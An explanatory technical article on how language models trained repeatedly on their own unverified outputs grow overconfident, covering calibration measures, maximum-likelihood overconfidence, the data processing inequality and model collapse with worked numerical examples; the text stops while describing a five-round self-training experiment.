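# Overconfidence in models trained on their own outputs without external testing

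## Confidence, calibration and the kinds of self-generated data

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the training text more probable. People used to write nearly all of that text. Developers now also train models on text that the same model, or its previous version, produced, partly because good human-written answers are expensive. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) point out in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that any model trained on recent web pages also takes in machine-written text by accident.

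Training a model on its own outputs without external testing can raise its confidence without making its answers more accurate. A model is overconfident when it is right less often than its confidence implies, for example when it assigns 90% confidence to each answer in a set and only 70% are correct. Detecting overconfidence requires a numerical measure of the model's confidence and a source of correct answers other than the model.

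### Reading a model's confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to its own answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) lists three kinds of methods for measuring it without further training: those based on output probabilities, on agreement among repeated answers, and on the confidence the model states in words.

Output probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of the letter the model picks. Suppose the model puts 0.30 on A, 0.20 on the other letters combined, and 0.50 on sentence openers such as "The". Its raw confidence in A is 0.30, but its confidence among the valid letters alone is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) recommend this normalised figure in *Know When You're Wrong*. For a free-form answer, they ask the model afterwards whether the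 answer is correct and divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Measuring agreement requires no access to probabilities. A researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer. If seven out of ten samples give that answer, agreement is 70%. Stated confidence takes even less computation, since the model just writes a number next to its answer, and it works on closed commercial models that do not expose their probabilities.

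These readings can differ widely, even for the same answer, because a token's probability depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five open models' answers to four question sets fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the models looked underconfident in 18 with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

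A model's stated confidence is generated text and need not track its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, five small models stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their own token confidence. On easier tasks, the difference in calibration between the two measures was usually small, and its direction varied. The mismatch may have an internal cause. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found the signals for calibration and stated confidence in orthogonal directions inside a model.

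Agreement has a different weakness. It measures how concentrated a model's answers are, and a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a fact. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put trivia questions to two current models and drew three further answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of those cases all three further answers repeated the error. The other model did this for two of its eight errors. With 99 questions per model, the sample is too small to estimate rates reliably, but it shows that a model's answers can be unanimous and wrong. A claim that training raised a model's confidence is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which measure of confidence rose.

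### Calibration, discrimination and temperature

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition, in which a fraction *p* of the answers with confidence *p* should be correct, for every *p* from 0 to 1. For example, 80 of 100 answers at 80% confidence should be right. No finite test can check every value of *p*, so in practice researchers sort answers into bands of confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right.

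Take 100 answers from an imaginary model that only ever uses two levels of confidence.

| Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 45 | 75% | 20 points |
| 40 | 65% | 24 | 60% | 5 points |
| All 100 | 83% (mean) | 69 | 69% | 14 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps and weights each band by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − mean confidence in band|

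In this example, the ECE is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.14. This equals the plain difference between 83% and 69% only because the model is overconfident in both bands. If it were underconfident in one, the errors would partly cancel in the plain difference but not in the ECE. The ECE alone therefore does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

ECE is an average, so it can hide poor calibration on part of a test set. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a model with an ECE of 0.045 over a whole Portuguese test set but 0.312 on its "datetime" requests. ECE also depends on how confidence is measured. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed it with raw and with normalised letter probabilities, and in the most extreme of their 125 comparisons, the same model on the same task had an ECE of 0.891 with one method and 0.066 with the other. Small test sets add sampling error.

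A user would also want to know whether a model's more confident answers are more likely to be right, which calibration doesn't measure. This property is called discrimination. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance. In the example, 69 right and 31 wrong answers make 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 720 pairs and lower confidence in 360, and the other 1,059 are ties. The AUROC is therefore 0.58, so this model's confidence barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

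Real models can also be worse calibrated on one subject than on another, yet better at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-30B's calibration error (ECE) was about seven times higher on trivia than on school mathematics (0.181 against 0.026). But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was better on trivia (0.859 against 0.787).

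What moves the first property is temperature. Before a model's raw scores become probabilities, one can divide them all by a number *T*:

probability of option *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where *z* stands for the raw scores. A *T* above 1 flattens the distribution and lowers confidence; a *T* below 1 does the reverse. The same dial controls how varied a model's answers are when one samples from it, and researchers also speak loosely of a model's temperature when they mean how sure it is overall.

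Suppose the 100 questions in the example had two options each. A confidence of 95% then corresponds to a difference of 2.94 between the raw scores, and 65% to a difference of 0.62. Dividing these differences by *T* = 2.7 lowers the confidence from 95% to 75% and from 65% to 56%. The ECE drops from 0.14 to about 0.02, but the AUROC stays at 0.58 because the same 60 answers, including the 15 most overconfident mistakes, still have higher confidence than the other 40. Assigning 69% to every answer would give perfect calibration, with an ECE of zero, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5 because the confidence would no longer help identify which answers to distrust.

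With two options, *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes, rescaling changes neither the model's choice nor the ranking of its answers by confidence. With three or more, the choice still stays the same, but the ranking can change because confidence in the top option also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which one question has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At *T* = 1 the model is more confident on the first question (0.576 against 0.512), but at *T* = 3 it is more confident on the second (0.428 against 0.411). Such swaps require finely balanced scores and don't necessarily favour the right answer. Temperature scaling, which fits *T* on questions with known answers, can therefore correct the level of confidence but not, in general, the ranking.

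Better discrimination requires better information. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, obtained some by combining measures of confidence. On mathematics, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.713, and averaging the stated confidence over eight samples raised it to 0.814. The unweighted mean of stated confidence and agreement among the sampled answers reached 0.842 with only two samples, so the errors in the two measures evidently differ somewhat.

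Entropy, another measure that recurs in work on self-training, describes how spread out a model's output distribution is. Its formula is −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the options. With natural logarithms, an even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69, a split of 95 to 5 has 0.20, and certainty has zero. Computing entropy does not require correct answers, so it is convenient to track during training. For the same reason, a fall in entropy does not distinguish a model that is learning from one that is growing more confident in its errors.

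### Learning from one's own output

An outside check is a test whose result does not depend on the model's own probabilities or judgements. Examples are a trusted label, a program run, a proof checker and a physical measurement. A vote among the model's samples or a second opinion from the same model does not qualify. A separate model acting as judge is a doubtful case. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) argues that such a judge scores by surface features, and that a model trained against it will find any feature that is easy to fake.

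The simplest way for a model to learn from its own output is fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, here the model's own answers. Each answer serves as a pseudo-label, meaning that training treats it as correct even if it is wrong. Sumit and colleagues built a simple version of this loop. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered 3,000 trivia questions, trained on its answers, and answered the same questions again, for five rounds. The training never used reference answers.

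Training a model on its own untested outputs can still improve it. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, discarded only empty and one-line responses, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's first-attempt success rate on a set of coding problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and all five of the other models they tried improved too. According to their explanation, cutting off improbable tokens during sampling removes distracting options where only one continuation is correct and keeps variety where several are. The benchmark's tests judged the programs only after training, but without those tests nobody could have known that the training had worked.

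The check can also be part of the training loop. Xie and colleagues trained a model on its own worked solutions to school mathematics problems, keeping only those whose answers matched a trusted answer key. Accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%. For code, the equivalent is to run each program and train only on the ones that work, as *The Verifier is the Curriculum* does.

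A developer without an answer key may instead keep only the answers in which the model is most confident. In the 100-answer example, keeping the 60 answers given at 95% confidence raises the share of correct training examples from 69% to 75%, but the model is then trained on 15 wrong answers as if they were correct. The filter can be no better than the model's discrimination, which is poor here. If the AUROC were near 1, the filter would work almost as well as an answer key, but measuring the AUROC requires an answer key. An outside check would mean grading the retained answers, or at least a random sample of them, against labels the model did not help produce.

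Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed training set with answers the model produces during training. The model gives several answers to a question, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. In the established method for mathematics and code, the reward comes from an external check, either a reference answer or a set of tests. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) contrasts this with rewards computed from the model's own output. The simplest is the majority-vote reward, which favors the most common answer. If five of eight samples give 12 and three give 15, only the five earn a reward. When the correct answer is 15, training has therefore made the model more confident in a wrong answer. Other rewards computed from the model's output directly favor low entropy or high token probability.

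According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), most of these formulas have the same underlying effect: they sharpen the model, concentrating its probability on answers it already preferred. Whether that helps depends on how often the preferred answer is right. The question is still open, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when a majority vote can replace verification. Adding an outside check to such a system only requires basing the reward on a reference answer or a test run instead of the vote, but the obstacle is that someone has to supply the answer or write the test.

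Confidence can rise faster than accuracy in such loops, though when this happens and who would notice remain open questions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that expected calibration error (ECE) could climb steadily when models repeatedly revised their own answers. In the loop that Sumit and colleagues ran, confidence drifted upward over five rounds while accuracy hardly moved.

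A developer could easily miss the overconfidence during that training, because falling entropy and growing agreement look like progress and accuracy benchmarks show no decline. Users act on the model's confidence, but they see its errors one at a time and usually don't track how often a "95%" turns out wrong. Detecting the problem requires recording the model's confidence and checking its answers against trusted ones, on questions that weren't used in training.

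## Why little data makes a model too sure

Suppose someone throws a coin five times and gets five heads. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a model to data, picks the setting that makes the observed data most probable. If *p* is the coin's chance of landing heads, the probability of five heads is *p*⁵, which is largest at *p* = 1. The best fit is therefore a coin that always lands heads, even though a fair coin gives five heads one time in 32.

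The error also occurs without a perfect streak. If many people each throw a fair coin five times, fit *p*, and bet on the side that came up more often, then out of every 32 people, on average 20 see a three-to-two split and are 60% confident in their side, ten see four to one and are 80% confident, and two see five of a kind and are 100% confident. Their average confidence is 69%, but they win only half their bets. Their estimates of *p* are right on average because excess heads and excess tails cancel out. Their confidence is too high because the same five throws choose the side and set its probability, so chance always raises the estimate for the chosen side. With 100 throws each, the average confidence falls to 54%.

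Ordinary training picks a single best fit. One remedy is to average over all the values of *p* that could have produced the data. If every value was equally plausible beforehand, then after five heads in five throws, the probability that the next throw lands heads is 6/7, or 86%.

### When the data are separable

Language models learn by the same principle. Training lowers the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. The parameter values with the lowest log loss are the maximum-likelihood fit. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 for a right answer at 90% confidence and 0.010 for one at 99%. For a wrong answer that leaves only 1% for the correct one, it is 4.6. While the model still makes mistakes on its training examples, the large loss on confident wrong answers limits its confidence. Once it gets every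 example right, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident.

Logistic regression, a simple classifier for yes-or-no questions, can become too sure when it is trained on little data. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose there is one feature and two training examples, a "yes" at +1 and a "no" at −1. A weight of 1 gives each correct label a probability of 73%, a weight of 5 gives it 99.3%, and a weight of 10 gives it 99.995%. Every increase in the weight lowers the loss, so there is no best weight.

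Statisticians call data separable when some weighted sum of the features is above a threshold for every "yes" and below it for every "no". Data with fewer examples than features are nearly always separable. Training then makes the weights grow without limit and pushes almost every output towards 0 or 1, even if the true answer to many of the questions is a matter of chance. The model's final confidence therefore depends partly on when the developer stops training.

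### More examples than parameters

It would be natural to conclude that overconfidence disappears once the examples outnumber the weights. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that for logistic regression it does not. Their assumptions favour the model. The *d* features are independent draws from a normal distribution, and a true set of weights generates the labels through the same logistic formula that the classifier uses, so the form of the model is exactly right. The classifier fits *n* examples with no penalty on large weights. For each output *p* above 50%, they define the gap

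Δₚ = *p* − (share of "yes" answers among cases where the model outputs *p*)

so a positive gap means overconfidence.

The theorem describes what happens when *n* and *d* both grow without limit while their ratio *d*/*n* stays at a small constant, κ. At every *p* between 50% and 100%, the gap then settles at a positive value:

Δₚ → *C*ₚκ + terms that shrink faster than κ

where *C*ₚ is a positive number that depends on *p* and on the size of the true weights. When κ is small, doubling the number of examples per feature roughly halves the gap, but the gap stays on the side of overconfidence. The average calibration error also shrinks in proportion to *d*/*n*.

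The conclusion in textbook theory is milder because the theory assumes that *d* stays fixed while *n* grows. The gap is then random, of order 1/√*n*, and about as likely to be negative as positive. Bai and colleagues argue that a fixed ratio of *d* to *n* is closer to practice.

Their proof traces the gap to two faults in the fitted weights, which are the wrong size and point in a slightly wrong direction. Write **w** for the true weights, **ŵ** for the fitted ones, θ for the angle between them, σ for the logistic formula and *Z* for a standard normal variable. Then

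Δₚ = *p* − average over *Z* of σ( (‖**w**‖/‖**ŵ**‖) · cos θ · σ⁻¹(*p*) + ‖**w**‖ · sin θ · *Z* )

Suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted weights are 20% too long, and the angle between the two is 26 degrees (invented figures). When the model outputs 90%, its sum is 2.20, but the sum under the true weights averages only 1.65. The error in direction also scatters the true sums around that average. Because the logistic curve flattens as it rises above 50%, this scatter lowers the average probability further, and the answer is "yes" about 83% of the time.

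The simulations used 100 features and 400, 1,000, 2,000 or 10,000 examples, with five generated datasets for each size. Logistic regression was overconfident at all four sizes, and more so with fewer examples. The theoretical curve almost matched the simulated one, although the theory describes the limit of infinitely many features.

Bai and colleagues also ran an experiment without their assumptions, fitting logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs of five kinds of object. They then replaced the true labels with pseudo-labels drawn at random from the fitted model's probabilities, and fitted a new model to those. The new model could exactly represent the probabilities that generated its labels, but it was still overconfident, more so than the model trained on the true labels.

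However, whether fitting makes a model overconfident or underconfident depends on the curve that turns sums into probabilities. The same researchers constructed a curve that produced underconfidence, though only for outputs between 50% and 51%.

*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) is a follow-up that extends the theory from very scarce to plentiful data. Its labels come from a slightly different curve than the one the classifier assumes. With noisy labels, the data were separable below about 2.4 examples per feature. There the gap between the classifier's confidence *p* and the true probability reached *p* − 0.5, so a case given 75% had a true probability of 50%. Because the weights grow without bound on separable data, most cases get almost 0% or 100%. The few others lie almost exactly on the dividing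 line, and the classifier has no information about them.

The gap shrank with more data but levelled off at about 0.001 because the two curves did not match. A gap that small is negligible, but real data never match a model's form exactly, so Clarté and colleagues do not expect more data to eliminate the gap in general.

Their comparison with the best possible classifier shows that logistic regression can be overconfident even when its accuracy has almost no room to improve. At ten examples per feature and a lower noise level, logistic regression got 17.4% of test cases wrong, and the best possible classifier got 17.3% wrong. The best classifier averages the predictions of all possible weights according to how plausible the data make them, much as the 6/7 calculation does for the coin, and its gap is zero at every *p*. But it needs to know the noise level and how the true weights arose, which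 nobody knows for real data.

The usual substitute is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In Clarté and colleagues' calculations, increasing the penalty turned overconfidence into underconfidence. Choosing the penalty's strength by log loss on validation data usually made the model less overconfident than choosing it by error rate, but the reverse was true when data were plentiful and noisy. Both methods gave nearly the same test error, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has little reason to prefer the better-calibrated model.

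### Better answers, worse probabilities

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found the same split between accuracy and confidence in a 110-layer deep network learning to sort images into 100 classes. Late in training, its log loss on test images began to rise again, while its error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was overfitting in its probabilities while its choice of class still improved.

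A model's accuracy can improve while its log loss gets worse. For example, a model that gets 71 of 100 two-option questions right, with 80% confidence in every answer, has a log loss of 0.63. If more training raises its score to 73 and its confidence to 95% in every answer, its log loss rises to 0.85. The larger penalty for the 27 wrong answers outweighs the gain from two more right ones.

Language models offer a recent parallel to those image classifiers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training to follow requests. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, since instruction tuning changes much else about a model.

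### Fine-tuning on few examples

Khan and Misri (2026) tested this more directly in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned a model of about 395 million parameters that reads a message, such as a support ticket, and gives a probability to each of several options. With few examples, the usual four passes through the data also mean few updates to the model. To separate the effect of few examples from that of few updates, they retrained on the small datasets for as many updates as the model receives when trained on the full 2,818 examples.

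| Examples | Passes | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 4 | 74.3% | 0.067 |
| 143 | 54 | 76.2% | 0.206 |
| 564 | 4 | 78.7% | 0.053 |
| 564 | 20 | 80.6% | 0.131 |

At both sizes, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, while the calibration error more than doubled. Each result comes from a single training run. A language model wrote all the training and test examples and their labels, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model's labels. However, an independent model disagreed with only 3.5% of the test labels.

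The repetition seems to have done more harm than the small number of examples. At the usual four passes, ECE didn't fall steadily as the dataset grew. It was 0.067 with 143 examples, 0.096 with 281, 0.041 on average with 564, and 0.070 with all 2,818. The training program also corrects its own temperature using a tenth of the examples it receives, but a tenth of 143 is only 14, too few to correct much.

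Wrong labels had the opposite effect. When Khan and Misri replaced 40% of the full dataset's labels with random wrong ones, accuracy dropped by 8.7 points, but the model's average confidence was 24 points below its accuracy. Part of this gap may come from the temperature correction, which also used the corrupted labels. Still, the result fits the account of separable data, since training on labels that contradict one another keeps confidence down. A model's own answers contradict one another much less, because they follow patterns the model already has.

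Training on familiar material appears to inflate confidence. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions by whether Llama3-8B, an open language model, already answered them correctly over several attempts. They then fine-tuned it on six equal-sized mixtures of known and unknown questions. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions grew, and was already worse when they made up a fifth of the mixture. With known questions only, test accuracy stopped improving after about 200 training steps while confidence kept climbing, and the model's average confidence ended above 85% on both right and wrong answers. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.77 at step 600, against 0.85 after training on unknown questions.

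A model's own answers are presumably an extreme case of familiar material, and some are also wrong. Wang and colleagues did not test this. They did find that removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another, so deleting such questions is not an easy cure.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed fine-tuned models over ten passes through the training data and found that the prediction rejection ratio, another measure of discrimination, could drop by as much as 0.29 after a single extra pass. The measure of confidence that worked best also changed during training. A developer who checks confidence once and then trains a little longer can't rely on the earlier result.

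### Why generated data do not enlarge the sample

Generating more data from the fitted model does not fix overconfidence caused by a small dataset, because the generated data add no evidence about the real world. If a coin lands heads five times in a row, for example, a model fitted to those throws may predict heads every time. All of 1,000 simulated throws would then land heads. Counted together, the 1,005 heads would look like overwhelming evidence that the coin never lands tails, even though only five of them came from the real coin.

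Information theory states the general rule as the data processing inequality. Suppose the real data depend on the world, the fitted model on the real data, and the generated data on the fitted model alone. Then

information about the world in the generated data ≤ information in the model ≤ information in the real data

where information means how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a language model, "the real data" include everything it learned from before. The inequality holds only while nothing else from the world gets in, and an outside check on the generated answers would add information.

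Counting generated examples as real ones makes error bars too narrow. If 100 real throws of a coin give 60 heads, the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval for the chance of heads runs from about 50% to 70%. If someone then adds 10,000 simulated throws of a coin with a 60% chance of heads, and these also give 60% heads, the same formula with 10,100 throws gives a standard error of 0.49 points and an interval from 59% to 61%.

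The simulated throws have not reduced the true uncertainty, because they come up heads about 60% of the time, and that figure may be several points off. They also add a little random error. The interval is about ten times too narrow. Over many repetitions, these "95%" intervals would contain the coin's true chance of heads only about 15% of the time.

Statisticians have a correction for results computed from generated data alone. Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, derive it for *m* generated examples from a model fitted to *n* real ones:

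corrected standard error = naive standard error × √(1 + *m*/*n*)

The 1 stands for the random error in the generated sample, and *m*/*n* stands for the error in the fitted model, which generating more data does not reduce. With *n* = 100 and *m* = 10,000, the factor is √101, or about 10.

This correction is a minimum, because it assumes that the generator has the right form and that its errors shrink at the usual rate. In simulations with artificial patient records, Decruyenaere and colleagues analysed generated records as if they were real and found far too many false positives (apparent effects where none existed), even where the estimates were right on average. The correction did not solve the problem for deep generative models, because their biases shrink more slowly than usual as the real sample grows. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024) gives the same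 basic diagnosis, that standard intervals ignore the size of the original dataset.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) points out that when a language model stands in for survey respondents, using too many simulated answers narrows the confidence interval around the model's average, so it misses the human average. It proposes limiting the number of simulated answers according to how far the model's answers differ from those of real people, which requires some real answers for comparison. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, list understated uncertainty among the common pitfalls of treating generated data as real, and warn that repeated training on such data can make a model's output less varied.

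The tenfold figure does not carry over directly to language models, because it concerns error bars on an estimate, while a language model's confidence concerns an answer. But the same counting mistake occurs in ordinary training, where the log loss gives a generated example the same weight as a real one. The mathematics above shows what this does to logistic regression. If someone refits the classifier to a very large number of labels drawn from its own probabilities, the new weights approach the old ones, so any overconfidence remains. If each label is instead the answer the classifier rates most likely, the data are separable, since the old weights already divide them perfectly. Confidence can then rise without limit, even though the labels add no new information about the world.

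### How accuracy can rise without new information

Training on generated data can still help, as it did in the programming experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that such training creates no information and explain the gains as easier access to information the model already holds. Computing the probability a model gives to a particular answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer can be intractable. A model may therefore give its highest probability to a correct answer that it rarely produces in ordinary use.

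One test of the idea was to draw 50 answers to each question and keep the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the standard method of choosing the most probable token at each step. Training a model on the selected answers preserved some of the benefit without needing 50 attempts per question. Like other forms of sharpening, the method relies on the model's preferred answers being right. For one small model on competition mathematics, correct answers did tend to have higher probability.

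Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who learns nothing new from the consequences of known facts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), argues that a real model, with limited computing power, can learn from having those consequences worked out, as mathematicians learn by deriving theorems from axioms they already accept. Their main example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. They propose a measure, epiplexity, of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and note that a high value does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

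AlphaZero had a check on its results, the rules of the game, which a language model trained on its own untested answers lacks. More computation can still help a model solve a mathematics problem, because the answer follows from things it may already have learned. But more computation can't establish whether a coin is fair from five heads in five flips, or supply a fact that was missing from the training data. On such questions, extra training on generated answers can make the model more confident without giving it new evidence.

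## What repeated training on its own answers does to a model's confidence

A normal distribution, or bell curve, is one of the simplest models that can generate data. It has two adjustable numbers, a mean and a variance, and it generates data by drawing random values. Suppose a researcher starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, draws 100 values, fits a new normal distribution to them, draws 100 values from that one, and keeps repeating the process without adding any more real data.

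The maximum-likelihood fit takes the average of the 100 values as the mean and their average squared distance from it as the variance. Because the average sits in the middle of the values, they lie a little closer to it than to the true mean, and the variance comes out slightly too small. With *n* values,

expected new variance = (*n* − 1)/*n* × old variance

With 100 values, the expected loss of variance is 1% a round, so after 100 rounds about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the original variance is left. A narrower distribution is a more confident prediction of where the next value will fall. The model's 95% interval now extends 1.19 either side of its mean instead of 1.96. If the mean is still 0, that interval contains only about 76% of values from the original distribution. By then the mean has typically drifted by about 0.8, which reduces the share to about 63%.

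### An unbiased fit still loses its spread

The standard correction for the variance, dividing the sum of squared distances by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, keeps the expected variance constant however many times training is repeated. Even with this correction, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the spread goes to zero with probability one.

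With the corrected formula, each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, so the average variance across runs stays the same. Most runs still lose variance because the changes compound. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99%. A few runs grow enough to keep the average constant. After 100 rounds, the median run has about 36% of its variance left with the corrected formula and about 13% with maximum likelihood. The expected figure for maximum likelihood, 37%, therefore overstates what remains in a typical run.

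Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 runs with an unbiased estimate and 100 values per round. About 10% of the runs had a variance of 0.05 or less after 100 rounds, and over 70% did after 500. By then, the largest variance in any run exceeded 10,000. They argue that the typical run matters more than the average because a language model developer carries out one sequence of training rounds, not thousands.

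The coin from the previous section behaves in the same way. Suppose someone estimates a coin's chance of landing heads from 100 throws, simulates 100 throws of a coin with that chance, estimates again, and so on. The estimate stays right on average, because its expected value never changes from one round to the next. But once a round produces 100 heads, the simulated coin lands heads in every later round. Suresh and colleagues show that every run ends in complete certainty, with a coin that always lands heads or always lands tails. If the first estimate is 60% heads, 60% of the runs end at heads and 40% at tails.

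Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave this kind of degradation the name researchers now use, model collapse. Suresh and colleagues found that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round, so with a million samples it would take on the order of a million rounds. Rare items disappear much sooner. By their formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, compared with about 97% for a word that occurs 20 times. Once a word disappears, the model gives it zero probability.

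Larger samples slow the process, and samples that grow from round to round can stop it. Xu and colleagues studied a version of the example in which the variance is known and only the mean needs fitting. They calculated that if the number of generated values doubles every round, the mean's expected squared error never exceeds twice that of the original fit. Adding new information from outside is another remedy. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that researchers believe a single outside data point could be enough.

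None of this explains why language models become more confident within a few rounds of training on thousands of their own answers. The sampling noise that narrows the bell curve would take far longer to have that effect.

### Why exact samples should change nothing on average

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, in small steps. For a training answer *y*, each step follows the gradient ∇ log *p*(*y*), the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log-probability of *y* fastest. If the model itself supplies the answers, each *y* turns up with probability *p*(*y*), so the average step follows

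Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × ∇*p*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality uses the derivative of a logarithm. The probabilities then cancel, leaving the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is 1 for any parameters, so its gradient is zero. Sumit and colleagues use this argument to show that self-training doesn't have to raise confidence.

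A question with two possible answers makes the balance visible. Say the model gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, and let *z* be the difference between their raw scores. Training on A pushes *z* up in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Training on B pushes it down in proportion to 0.9. The model produces A nine times as often, but each B pushes nine times as hard:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Occasional unlikely answers keep the model's confidence from rising. Anything that removes these answers or weakens their effect makes the model more confident.

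The argument applies to the average over all the answers the model could give, whereas a training run uses a finite number of them. It also holds only for the parameters that produced the answers, and these change as soon as training begins.

### Truncated samples and repeated passes

Most developers alter the model's probabilities before sampling from them. A common method, top-*p* sampling, ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 95%, and discards the others. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, the first two reach 96%, so the sampler discards the third. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 100% raises the first token's from 90% to 93.75%. Training on such samples pulls the model towards 93.75%. Once the token reaches 95%, the sampler always picks it, so every further example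 pushes its probability up.

Truncation narrows the distribution even with unlimited samples, because it discards the tails that kept the distribution wide. In the bell-curve example, suppose the researcher discards the most extreme 5% of the values in each round, half from each end. The variance then falls by about 24% a round instead of 1%, leaving only about 6% of the original variance after ten rounds.

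Fitting each answer more than once, by contrast, pushes the model towards certainty. The first pass moves the parameters towards the sampled answer, so that answer is no longer a fresh sample from the current model, and the second pass pulls towards it again. If training continued on one sampled answer until the fit was perfect, the model in the two-option example would end up 100% confident in A nine times out of ten and 100% confident in B the tenth time. The probability of A, averaged over these outcomes, would still be 90%, but the model would be certain every time. Two passes move it only a little way towards that certainty.

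Training on a finite sample has the same effect, but more weakly, because even a single pass over one answer per question moves the model towards the answers that happened to be sampled. Whether these effects matter in practice depends on how large each one is, which Sumit and colleagues set out to measure.

### Five rounds with a small model

In a preprint, Sumit and colleagues put Qwen3-1.7B through the five-round loop described earlier, using a pool of 3,000 factual questions. They switched off the model's reasoning mode, sampled answers of at most 32 tokens at a temperature of 1 with a top-*p* threshold of 95%, and trained for two passes. Each round continued from the previous round's model. They ran the standard loop three times with different random seeds.

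The model from each round answered the same 600 multiple-choice exam questions, none of which appeared in the training pool. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option letter, corrected for its general bias toward some letters.

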